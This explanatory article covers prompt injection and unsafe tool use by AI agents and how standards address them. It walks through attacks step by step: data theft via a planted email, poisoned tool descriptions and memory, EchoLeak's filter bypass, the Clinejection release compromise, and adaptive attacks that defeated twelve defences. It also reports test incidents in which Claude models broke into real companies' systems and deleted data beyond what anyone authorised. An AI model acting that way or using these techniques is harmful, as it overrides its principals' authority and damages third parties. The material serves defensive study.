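# Prompt injection and unsafe tool use as security requirements in AI management and security standards

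## What are prompt injection and unsafe tool use, and what kinds of standard address them?

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model, the kind of AI system that produces text by continuing the text it receives. The attacker gets instructions into the model's input, and the model follows them as though they came from someone entitled to give them. When such models only answered questions, the usual result was a wrong or embarrassing answer. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act in pursuit of a goal. It can send email, run code and change databases, so the same attack may now lead to a stolen file or a false payment. Agents can also do harm without an attacker, when they use a tool wrongly or go further than anyone authorised. Standards bodies, government agencies and legislators have published documents relevant to these risks, which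 differ considerably in what they require or recommend and in whom they apply to.

### How an agent works

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an agent as software that repeatedly prompts a model, acts on the output (by calling a function, for instance) and puts the result into the next prompt. Suppose a company gives its staff an agent that can read and send mail and edit a calendar. An employee asks it to go through the morning's supplier messages and note when each payment is due.

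1. The software assembles a text. First comes the system prompt, which holds the standing instructions of the operator (the company that runs the assistant), then a description of the tools, then the employee's request.
2. The model reads this text and produces a tool call, a structured request that names the mail tool and gives the search terms.
3. Other software carries out the search. The model never runs anything itself, as Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains; it only emits the request.
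4. The software adds the messages it found to the text, and the model reads the whole again, now with the suppliers' words in it.
5. The model produces another call, this time to the calendar. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* describes the same cycle for the company's own agent software: the model evaluates the prompt, calls tools, receives the results and starts again, until the task is done.

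The loop can run for a long time without a person checking it. According to *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI's description of its coding agent, an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and the prompt grows with the conversation. After a few dozen calls, most of the prompt may well come from sources other than the operator and the employee.

### Why instructions and data run together

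The model receives the operator's rules, the employee's request and the suppliers' messages as one sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From that sequence, it predicts which token is likely to come next, then the one after that. This procedure does not distinguish instructions from information. David C makes this point in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which says there is only ever the "next token".

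Prompt injection is named after SQL injection, a similar-looking problem in older software. In an SQL injection, a visitor to a website types a fragment of a database command into a form, the site's software pastes the entry into its own command, and the database runs both. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the entry to the database separately, so the database cannot run the entry as a command.

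On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside published examples in which GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, was asked to translate a sentence but followed the instructions in it instead. The next day, Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, pointed out that developers were building products by joining untrusted text to their own instructions, and proposed the name "prompt injection". He hoped for an equivalent of the parameterised query, which keeps data separate from commands in a database. By April 2023 he had added a note that such a fix looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the current design of language models.

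Developers wrap each piece of text in role tags that label its source as the operator, the user, the model itself or a tool, and they train models to give each role a different level of authority. Models should treat text with a tool tag as information, never as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether models keep track of these tags. They put the same passages of ordinary web text under each tag in turn and trained small classifiers to identify the tag from the model's internal activity. Because only the tag varied, the classifiers could not rely on differences in the passages.

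Ye and colleagues then ran the classifiers over a short conversation about gardening. The parts that held the model's own reasoning scored 85% on average as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with every tag removed, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's words. The scores followed the style of the writing, and the label hardly affected them. This result comes from one conversation and one fairly small model, gpt-oss-20b, but the researchers report a similar pattern in other models and for other roles, including user-style text under a tool tag. For the mail assistant, this means that a supplier's message that sounds like a request from the employee can gain some of the employee's authority.

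### Direct and indirect injection, and two neighbours

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the system. An employee might type instructions meant to override the operator's rules, perhaps to make the assistant reveal its system prompt. In an early public case, three days after Willison proposed the name, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that replied to any post about remote work. Strangers soon got it to write things unrelated to jobs.

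Indirect prompt injection needs no access to the system. The attacker puts instructions in something the agent will later read, such as a web page, an email or a file in a code repository. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against real products, including Microsoft's Bing Chat. They observed that people had until then assumed that whoever was prompting the model was its user. David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs and is deceived because one candidate has hidden a line in theirs telling the model to approve it. Vassilev and colleagues make this a general distinction, since a third party mounts an indirect injection and the victim is in many cases the system's main user.

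People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, as Willison (2024) complained. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get past the restrictions on what a model may produce, such as instructions for something dangerous. Prompt injection concerns whose instructions the model follows, and the resulting action may be ordinary. Forwarding an email, for example, breaks no content rule but does harm if the wrong person asked for it. A filter that looks for forbidden subjects could therefore miss an injection. Vassilev and colleagues note that an attacker may combine the two by putting jailbreaking techniques inside an indirect injection.

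Data poisoning happens earlier than prompt injection. The attacker corrupts a model's training data, and the flaw becomes part of the model wherever anyone uses it. Prompt injection acts on a trained model while it runs and leaves the model unchanged, so removing the planted text normally ends the attack. Removal fails if the agent has copied the text into memory that lasts between sessions, a possibility that Greshake and colleagues raised in 2023. Researchers also speak of "poisoning" a knowledge base when they plant a document in a collection that a model searches while answering. Vassilev and colleagues list that technique under indirect prompt injection because it involves no training.

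### Unsafe tool use, with and without an attacker

Unsafe tool use is a tool call that causes harm or exceeds the agent's authority. Prompt injection is one way to cause it. An agent pursuing an attacker's goal because of an injected instruction is a hijacked agent, and the damage it can do depends on its tools. David C suggests judging the impact by the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. By that measure, an injected instruction could make the mail assistant send the company's correspondence to a stranger, while a model that can only write summaries would produce a bad summary.

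An agent can make the same harmful tool call without being attacked. If asked to tidy the calendar, the assistant might delete meetings it judged out of date. It might send a contract to the wrong person because two people share a surname. If it lacks permission to reach its goal one way, it might use another that the operator forgot to block.

Some cases fall in between. A supplier might write "please cancel the earlier order" in a message meant in good faith for a human reader, and the assistant might carry it out. No one planted an attack, but the model treated information as an instruction, which is also what makes injection possible. Greshake and colleagues noted incidents in which retrieved text had accidentally triggered unwanted behaviour.

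The difference between attack and accident matters for standards because some security documents cover only attacks. Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that design and implementation flaws cause failures without an adversary, but place those failures outside their scope. A company that based its list of risks on their catalogue alone would cover the planted email but miss the deleted meetings. Some controls (technical or organisational measures that reduce a risk) work on both, such as requiring the assistant to ask before it deletes anything.

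### Four kinds of document

A management system standard sets requirements for how an organisation runs its processes, not for how a product performs. One such standard for AI is ISO/IEC 42001, which the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in 2023. Management system standards are based on a cycle called plan-do-check-act. For the mail assistant, planning means identifying what could go wrong, including a supplier's message that carries instructions, and choosing controls, such as a rule that a person approves every outgoing message. Doing means putting the rule into operation. Checking means using logs and test results to find out whether staff read the messages before approving them. If they don't, the company acts by changing the control, then begins the cycle again.

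An audit checks whether all this happens by systematically comparing evidence with stated criteria: the auditor reads records, interviews staff and examines a sample of cases. Organisations audit themselves, and they can also hire an outside certification body, which issues a certificate if it finds that the management system meets the standard. ISO writes standards but does not issue certificates. A certificate applies to a stated scope and commonly lasts three years, with shorter audits in between. Customers have reason to read the scope, because it may leave out the agent they care about. Even when the agent is in scope, the certificate is evidence about how the company manages risk. An auditor does not have to attack the assistant to confirm that the company tested it against injection and dealt with the results.

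A baseline of technical requirements applies more directly to the AI system itself than a management standard does. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, adopted one in December 2025 as EN 304 223. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) covers a system from design to disposal and lists indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software. It overlaps with management standards because several of its principles concern people and procedures, such as raising staff awareness of threats. An assessor would check those principles much as an auditor checks compliance with a management standard.

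Each numbered statement in such a standard is a provision. A provision with "shall" is a requirement, and one with "should" is a recommendation. If a provision read "the operator shall log every tool call", a company without logs could not claim to conform. If it read "should", the company could leave out the logs and still conform, though it would be wise to have a reason. ETSI forbids "must" except in direct citation, and ISO's drafting rules also keep it out of requirements, to avoid confusion with legal duties. "Shall" binds only those who claim to meet the standard or whom a law or contract obliges to meet it, although in everyday English it sounds like an order to everybody.

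Voluntary guidance contains no such requirement. NIST's catalogue of attacks, for example, names attacks, describes defences and their limits, and includes a notice that it lacks the force of law. It also makes no recommendation on how much risk an organisation should accept. Its influence comes through other documents that borrow its terms or build on it. One of these is NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, still in development, which will adapt the agency's general list of security controls to particular uses of AI, including single agents and groups of agents. The title uses "super intelligence" because of a White House executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, under which US agencies write "SI" for "AI". The overlays project, formerly COSAiS, is now COSIS, and the NIST centre formerly called CAISI is now the Center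 for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Unlike all of these, a law is compulsory. The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act, a regulation of June 2024, places duties on the companies and systems within its scope, and authorities can fine those who breach them. Laws of this kind tend to require a result, such as an appropriate level of cybersecurity, and leave the technical detail to standards. A company may therefore study a voluntary standard to work out how to comply with the law.

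## How can injected text turn an agent into an attacker?

An injected instruction causes harm through tools that the operator gave the agent for good reasons. Suppose a furniture maker gives its purchasing staff an AI agent that can read the mailbox suppliers write to, search the company's records of contracts and prices, and send mail from the purchasing department's address. A competitor wants to know what the company pays for timber.

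### A purchasing assistant, step by step

The competitor sends an email to the suppliers' mailbox that never mentions AI. Most of it is about delivery dates for oak and beech. Further down, in the same businesslike tone, the competitor asks the recipient to compile the current timber prices and contract end dates and send them to an outside address, supposedly to reconcile some accounts.

1. On Monday morning a buyer asks the assistant which timber deliveries are due this week. The model reads the operator's rules, the tool descriptions and the question, and produces a call that searches the mailbox for timber deliveries.
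2. The mail system checks the account behind the call. The assistant's account may read this mailbox, so the system returns five messages, four from suppliers and one from the competitor.
3. The software adds all five to the model's input, below the buyer's question, with a tag that marks them as the output of a tool. The request for prices takes up a few lines in several pages of text and sounds like something a colleague might want. The model treats it as part of the job and produces a call to the records tool.
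4. The records system checks the account as well. The assistant has permission to look up prices because buyers need them all day long, and the system returns the list.
5. The model produces a call to send mail, with the price list in the body and the competitor's address as the recipient. The mail server receives an ordinary message from an account that writes to outside addresses every hour, and delivers it.
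6. The model tells the buyer, correctly, that three deliveries are due.

Each system checked whether the assistant's account had permission for the action, and it did, so nobody needed to steal a password or exploit a bug in the mail server. A tool call contains the search terms or the recipient, but not the text that led the model to produce it. The records system therefore cannot distinguish a lookup for the buyer from a lookup for the competitor. The buyer also has little reason to be suspicious, because the answer they received was right.

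### The confused deputy

Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone misleads it into using authority that they lack themselves. The term predates language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a loss at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code, had permission to write to its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. That directory also held the company's billing file. Users could tell the compiler where to put its debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost.

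Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters" and could not keep their authority separate. It should have used the company's authority to write the statistics and the user's to write the debugging output. He proposed using capabilities, which are tokens that each identify a file and authorise the holder to write to it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability for it to give.

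The purchasing assistant has the same problem but can receive instructions from many more people, since anyone who knows the mailbox address can send it text. The remedy only partly carries over. In Hardy's compiler, a programmer could attach the user's authority at the step where the compiler used the name supplied by the user. A language model has no such step, because its call to the records tool results from the whole input at once. For this reason, David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies. He argues that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of confusion, and that a system unable to tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use of a language model.

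### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three conditions that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. The purchasing assistant meets all three, with one tool for each. Without the records tool, it would have less private data to leak, although the mailbox probably holds some. If it read only mail from colleagues, the competitor would need another way to get injected text to it.

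A way to send data out is the hardest of the three conditions to recognise. Willison notes that any tool that can make a web request provides one, including a tool that loads an image, and so does a link that the user clicks. He lists fourteen cases from April 2023 to February 2025 in which he or researchers had seen such attacks work on products including ChatGPT, Google Bard, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route the data took. These fixes leave the model as easy to mislead as before, and they do not protect a user who combines tools from several makers and accidentally creates a new route.

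The trifecta describes data theft, but an attacker with a different goal may need only untrusted content and a tool that can take consequential actions. If the purchasing assistant could also change a supplier's bank details, for example, a fraudulent email could redirect next month's payments without the assistant revealing any data.

### Where the hostile text comes from

Injected text can reach a model through web pages and documents as well as email, as with the job applicant's CV and its hidden line. Coding agents read a great deal of material from other people. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, reported that hidden text in Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software projects, could get a coding agent to read sensitive data with the developer's own permissions.

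**Tool descriptions.** Each tool comes with a description that helps the model decide when and how to use it, and the model reads this before it opens any emails. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for connecting agents to tools and data from different suppliers. Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) showed how a malicious supplier could exploit these descriptions. The researchers built a tool that added two numbers, but its description also told the model to read two private files and pass their contents along in a spare field. One file held credentials for other tools, and the other held a key for logging in to other computers. When the researchers connected the tool to Cursor, an AI code editor, its agent followed the instructions. Cursor did ask the user to approve the call, but the dialog did not show the contents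 of the spare field.

In a second experiment, Invariant Labs connected the adding tool alongside a trusted tool for sending email. This time the adding tool's description falsely claimed that, for technical reasons, the email tool had to send every message to one particular address. The agent then sent all mail to that address, even when the user had named a different recipient. The agent did not have to call the malicious tool, because the tool's description was already in the model's input. In the furniture maker's case, a currency converter could divert the purchasing assistant's email in the same way.

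Invariant Labs also pointed out that checking a tool at installation is not enough, because a supplier can change the tool's description after the user has approved it. Fixing the tool to a reviewed version helps only if the software enforces that version. *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026) describes a flaw disclosed in September 2026 that affected four leading coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI). The agents requested the reviewed version of a plugin but never verified that the files they received matched it.

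**Stored memory.** An instruction saved in an assistant's memory can also influence later sessions. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying this for advertising. Clicking a "Summarize with AI" button on their websites sent the visitor's assistant a prompt that also told it, for example, to remember the company as a trusted source. Microsoft counted more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries. The count covers attempts, so it does not show how often an assistant stored the instruction. A supplier that planted such an instruction in a purchasing assistant could gain an advantage in every later comparison of offers.

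Coding agents look for configuration and instruction files in the folder where they are working. Developers use these files to tell the agent how to build and test a project, so the agent is supposed to follow them. An attacker who can place a file in the right folder therefore gains some of the developer's authority. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a news report from the anoni.net community, describes a case that the company Forever Security published on 22 October 2026. An instruction file found in a Downloads folder had been written to make OpenAI's Codex install a malicious package. The file was plain Markdown text and did not contain the package itself.

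**Messages from other agents.** Companies increasingly divide work between agents. One might read suppliers' email and pass tasks to another that has access to the payment system. The second agent receives only the first agent's request, not the email, so an instruction injected into the email can look like an ordinary internal request.

### Eighteen models, three routes

In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tested whether three of these routes could each be used to make an agent install malware on the computer it ran on, which would give the attacker remote control of it. They used 18 models that were current in July 2025, from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, and ran the agents on a standard Linux installation with an ordinary user's permissions.

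The malicious text contained the program in encoded form, commands to unpack and start it, and a message meant to persuade the model to run them. Lupinacci and colleagues combined three versions of the commands with two of the message to make six prompts, and tried each up to three times on every model. They counted an attack as successful when the program started and connected to the attacker's machine.

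In the direct attack, the text was in the user's own prompt. For the second route, the researchers hid the text in tiny white letters in a document in the agent's knowledge base, then had an innocent user ask a question that led the agent to retrieve the document. The third route used the same document but two agents. The first could read documents but had no access to the command line, so it passed the commands to a second agent that did. The figures below are from the latest version of the paper and differ from those in earlier versions.

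| Route | What the agent that ran the malware received | Models that ran it at least once |
|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | A user's prompt | 17 of 18 (94.4%) |
| Poisoned document | Hidden text in a retrieved file | 15 of 18 (83.3%) |
| Peer agent | A request from another agent | 18 of 18 (100%) |

A model counts as vulnerable in these percentages if an attack succeeded even once in up to eighteen runs, so they don't measure the chance that a single attack works. The researchers also report success rates for particular prompts, which are closer to what an attacker with one attempt could expect. The best prompt for the poisoned document succeeded 78% of the time, and the best for the peer agent succeeded every time. The next section covers success rates on current models.

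Every model that ran the malware from a document also answered the user's question correctly, as the purchasing assistant did. Under direct attack, five models identified the commands as malicious in their reasoning but ran them anyway. These models seemed to treat having a tool as permission to use it, which Lupinacci and colleagues call "capability implies permission".

Three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4) refused the commands when they appeared in the document but ran them when another agent passed them on, even without a persuasive message. Llama 4 had also refused them from a user. The researchers conclude that models apply weaker safeguards to requests from other agents. That may be right, but the second agent's only job was to carry out the instructions it received and return the output, which may also partly explain why it complied. Either way, a company that builds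 a system like this has separated the agent that reads the suspicious document from the agent that could refuse to act on it.

The name of a tool can be a poor guide to what it can do. The researchers replaced the command line with a tool meant only to check whether another computer was reachable, and tried it with three of the models. The direct and document attacks still worked because the model put a second command after the computer's address, and the tool passed both to the operating system. The peer-agent attack failed because the second agent extracted only the address. It worked again on all three models with a tool based on a standard file-search program, which has an option to run other programs on the files it finds.

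The agents in these tests had only simple instructions to work securely and no added defences. Lupinacci and colleagues chose this setup to test whether the models' own training was protection enough. A well-defended product might therefore do much better.

### EchoLeak: a theft without a click

Microsoft 365 Copilot, by contrast, had several layers of defence. It answers employees' questions by retrieving material from their mailboxes, files and chats. Researchers at Aim Labs found that an email from any outside sender could make it leak that material. They named the flaw EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025. It is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. Ravia (2025) gives the discoverers' account of the attack in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*.

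Copilot reads an email only when it seems relevant to a question. The researchers wrote a long email with sections on many ordinary office subjects, such as leave and training new staff, so that a wide range of questions would retrieve it. They got past Microsoft's filter for injected instructions by phrasing the instructions as though they were for the human recipient, much as the competitor did in the purchasing example.

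Copilot could not send mail by itself, so the attack needed another way to get the data out. The instructions made Copilot put the most sensitive information it could find into the web address of an image in its answer. The browser would load the image automatically, and its request would send the information to whoever owned the address. Microsoft had two safeguards against this. Copilot removed outside links from its answers, but it missed a less common way of writing them. The browser page accepted images only from approved sites, but one of these was a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request, so the researchers sent the image request through it. They also had Copilot leave the email out of its list of sources.

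*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that Microsoft deployed a fix in May 2025 and that the public learned of the flaw on 11 June. Microsoft found no evidence that anyone had used it against customers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft scored the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 7.5 (high).

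Ravia argues that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious page or severely limited what the attacker could take, and that EchoLeak did neither. This is more convincing than Reddy and Gujral's broader claim that EchoLeak is the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to take data from a product in real use, which is hard to accept without qualification given Willison's fourteen cases. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, as was ShadowLeak, a similar attack later in 2025 on ChatGPT's Deep Research agent that also began with an email. In ShadowLeak, the agent made the outgoing request from OpenAI's servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* points out that the victim's company might therefore find no trace of the theft on its own computers.

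### Cline: from a bug report to a software release

The next case led to an unauthorised release that reached users. Cline is an open-source coding agent, and its developers manage it on GitHub, where anyone with an account can report a problem by opening an "issue". On 21 December 2025 the developers added an AI agent, based on Anthropic's Claude, to sort these issues. Cline's *Post-mortem* acknowledges that the agent could run shell commands and that any GitHub user could trigger it. Each issue's title went straight into the model's prompt.

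This agent had few formal permissions. It could read the project's code but not change it, and it could reply to issues. However, it shared a cache, a store of reusable files, with the job that built and published Cline's nightly releases. That job had the credentials for publishing Cline. An attacker who got the agent to run code could fill the cache until GitHub removed the legitimate files, put malicious ones in their place and wait for the nightly job to load them.

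Adnan Khan, a security researcher, discovered the flaw and reported it on 1 January 2026. In *Clinejection*, written under the name adnanthekhan, he says that Claude ran his test commands in every attempt on a copy of the project. Cline did not act on the report until he published it on 9 February. It then removed the agent within 30 minutes and began to replace its credentials, but deleted the wrong one and left an exposed credential active. On 17 February an unknown person used that credential to publish a new version of Cline's command-line program, which also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, on users' machines. The release stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) repeats an estimate of roughly 4,000 downloads. OpenClaw is legitimate software, and Cline found no malicious code in the release.

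LWN reports that the attacker obtained the credential through the injected issue title. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and he calls the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but he could not confirm that the attacker used it. Both the vulnerability and the unauthorised release are certain, and the first probably led to the second. Cline itself described letting a model run shell commands on untrusted input as "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access".

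### Harm that nobody injected

In 2026 AI agents also broke into real companies' systems without any attacker to mislead them. Anthropic disclosed three such incidents on 30 July, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found a fourth. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, examines what went wrong. All four incidents happened in cybersecurity tests run by the same outside partner. In each test, Claude models had to retrieve a secret from a target computer in a fictional scenario. A configuration error had connected the models to the open internet, although the prompts stated that they had no internet access. The prompts also did not specify which systems were part of the exercise.

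Anthropic describes one run in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a real security vendor's database. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data in bulk and deleting records. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts, then stopped when it identified them as real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task.

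Anthropic first considered the incidents closer to operational failures because the models had kept referring to the internet as a simulation. After further analysis, it also blamed the models for interpreting evidence in whatever way let them continue and for pursuing the task even where this could do harm. In one experiment, the researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in its original run with stronger signs that its surroundings were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions did not change much until the evidence was unambiguous. Opus 4.7 had correctly recognised its target as a real company but assumed that the attack was allowed. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added signs that nobody had authorised the attack.

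A prompt injection filter would have had nothing to detect in these runs, because it looks for instructions from someone with no right to give them, and these instructions came from the people running the test. A rule that the model should obey its operator and treat everything else as information would not have helped either, because the models were pursuing the operator's task but misjudged where it ended. If a buyer asked the purchasing assistant to find out a supplier's stock levels, it could make the same mistake by logging in to the supplier's system with a password from an old email. This could happen even if the buyer's request was genuine and every message in the mailbox was harmless.

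The comparison with an office assistant is limited because the models in these tests were instructed to attack computers and ran without the usual safeguards against misuse. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. The false statement about internet access also does not fully explain the behaviour. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

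The controls that would have worked restrict what an agent does or can reach, whatever its reasons. Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if the test systems had been isolated from the internet as intended. It also tested several monitors on the records of the three incidents it had studied in depth. Its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught the behaviour. Other monitors, which reviewed the models' written reasoning afterwards, missed the Mythos 5 case because the model had concluded that everything was simulated and the monitoring accepted the same reasoning.

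## How often do the attacks succeed, and can the weakness be removed?

The success rate depends heavily on whether the attacker adapts. Some tests replay a fixed list of old attacks, while in others an attacker watches how the system responds and rewrites the text until it works. When Anthropic replayed known attacks against Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, about one attempt in 500 succeeded. In 2025, adaptive attackers got past twelve published defences, and most of those attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time.

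### A competition with 464 attackers

In late 2025 the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition with the UK AI Security Institute, the US centre then called CAISI, and several AI developers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the three-week contest, in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task and let the attacker write one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an email or a code comment. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent messages. The attacker has to make the assistant mark an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

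In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no hint of it. Software checked the action, and a language model graded the reply.

Attacks succeeded at least once against all 13 models. Of 271,588 attempts, 8,648 (3.2%) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The average success rate was highest against agents that used business tools, like the furniture maker's purchasing assistant, at 4.8%, compared with 3.1% for agents that operated a computer screen and 2.5% for coding agents. More capable models were not reliably safer, as the correlation between attack success rates and models' scores on a hard science test was weak and could have been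 chance.

These attackers did adapt, since they saw the agent's reply at once and could revise their text before submitting it for judging. Successful attacks kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the participants did not seem to be running out of ideas.

Dziemian and colleagues call their success rates an upper bound for a single message, because participants saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which tool call to aim for. A competitor emailing the furniture maker would have neither advantage. But the rates can also understate the danger, because they count every trial run as an attempt. Someone who failed with 49 versions and succeeded with the fiftieth would have a success rate of 2% but still have a working attack. Participants also could not continue the conversation after the agent replied. VentureBeat reports that when the testing company Promptfoo tried to jailbreak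 OpenAI's GPT-5.2, its success rate rose from 4.3% to 78.5% over several turns.

The researchers then replayed 2,679 of the winning attacks against every model. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, worked on Opus 4.5. An attack developed against a strong model therefore also threatens users of weaker ones. Attackers used one template to tell the agent that it was inside a simulation with its own control panel. With small changes, this template worked on nine models and in 21 of the 41 scenarios.

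The competition has become a regular event. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the company Reflection, lists five more rounds between early 2026 and August, and a new three-week contest in which the agents under attack run with the software that surrounds them in real products. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) proposes a more controlled adaptive approach, which isolates individual variables and draws on a study of 14 models. This would help with a weakness of open competitions, where participants choose which models and scenarios to attack and a few skilled people can strongly influence the results.

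### Results for newer models

Developers publish prompt injection results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. In a comparison from early 2026, VentureBeat found that only Anthropic reported how success rates rose with repeated attempts and gave results with and without its safeguards. Google gave only relative improvements.

Anthropic now uses a benchmark it developed with Gray Swan and the British and American institutes. According to TechFeed, the benchmark contains 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios and replaced an older one on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score. A single attempt succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2% against Opus 5. With fifteen attempts, the rates rose to 5.5% and 2.0%. Because the attacks come from an existing collection, these figures are weak evidence of how often an attacker who studies the new model would succeed.

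Gray Swan also makes Shade, an automated attacker that adapts. VentureBeat reports that Shade succeeded in 7.03% of single attempts against Opus 4.8 as a coding agent, or 2.09% with Anthropic's safeguards on. The rate without safeguards is fourteen times the model's 0.5% rate on the fixed collection, though the comparison is rough because the scenarios differ. Even so, a buyer who saw only the 0.5% figure would get a very different impression of the model.

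Browser agents show the largest improvement. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic had professional red-teamers attack 129 web environments that it had kept out of the model's training, and VentureBeat's headline figure for the attack success rate was 31% before safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. That result is stronger evidence if the red-teamers rewrote their attacks for Opus 5. Even if they did, 129 scenarios is a fairly small sample. If the scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent might meet, zero failures would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate of up to 2.3%.

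Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test. But it refused malicious requests from users less often than any other model in the comparison. Resisting injection and refusing malicious requests are separate properties, so a good score on one does not guarantee a good score on the other.

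OpenAI reported on 7 October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). It therefore failed on about one direct injection in 10,000 and one indirect injection in 35. A single score does not show how the failure rate grows as an attacker keeps trying.

Google's models have improved since Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly in the competition. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed the winning attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. In *FrontierBreach*, the security company PromptArmor describes its test as the only known benchmark in which any attack on Gemini 4 Carbon succeeded. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in finding attacks that others miss, but if its claim is right, the model resisted every attack in all other known benchmarks and was still vulnerable.

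### Twelve defences and an attacker who adapts

In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested twelve published defences against attacks designed for each one (Nasr, Carlini et al., *The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). The original papers for most of these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Typically, a program repeatedly proposed attack texts, scored how close each came to working, and revised the best ones. In one version, a language model did the revising.

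| Defence | How it works | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the trusted text and tells the model to concentrate on it | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds a prompt optimised to prevent jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on examples of jailbreaks | 100% |
| StruQ | Trains the model on examples of injections | 100% |
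| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections when it acts as an agent | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Use a separate detector to flag unsafe text | Over 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Uses a separate detector to flag unsafe text | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether the text distracts a model from repeating a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the agent again without the user's request and looks for the same tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

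Prompt Sandwiching shows how a fixed test can make a defence look stronger than it is. On AgentDojo, a public benchmark for agents, the standard attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time. The defence repeats the user's task, which should refocus the model if injected text has distracted it. The adaptive attack presented the malicious steps as something the agent had to do first to complete that task. In the purchasing example, the competitor's email might say that the delivery dates are available only to customers who have confirmed their current prices. Reminding the assistant about the delivery dates would then, if anything, make the attack more persuasive.

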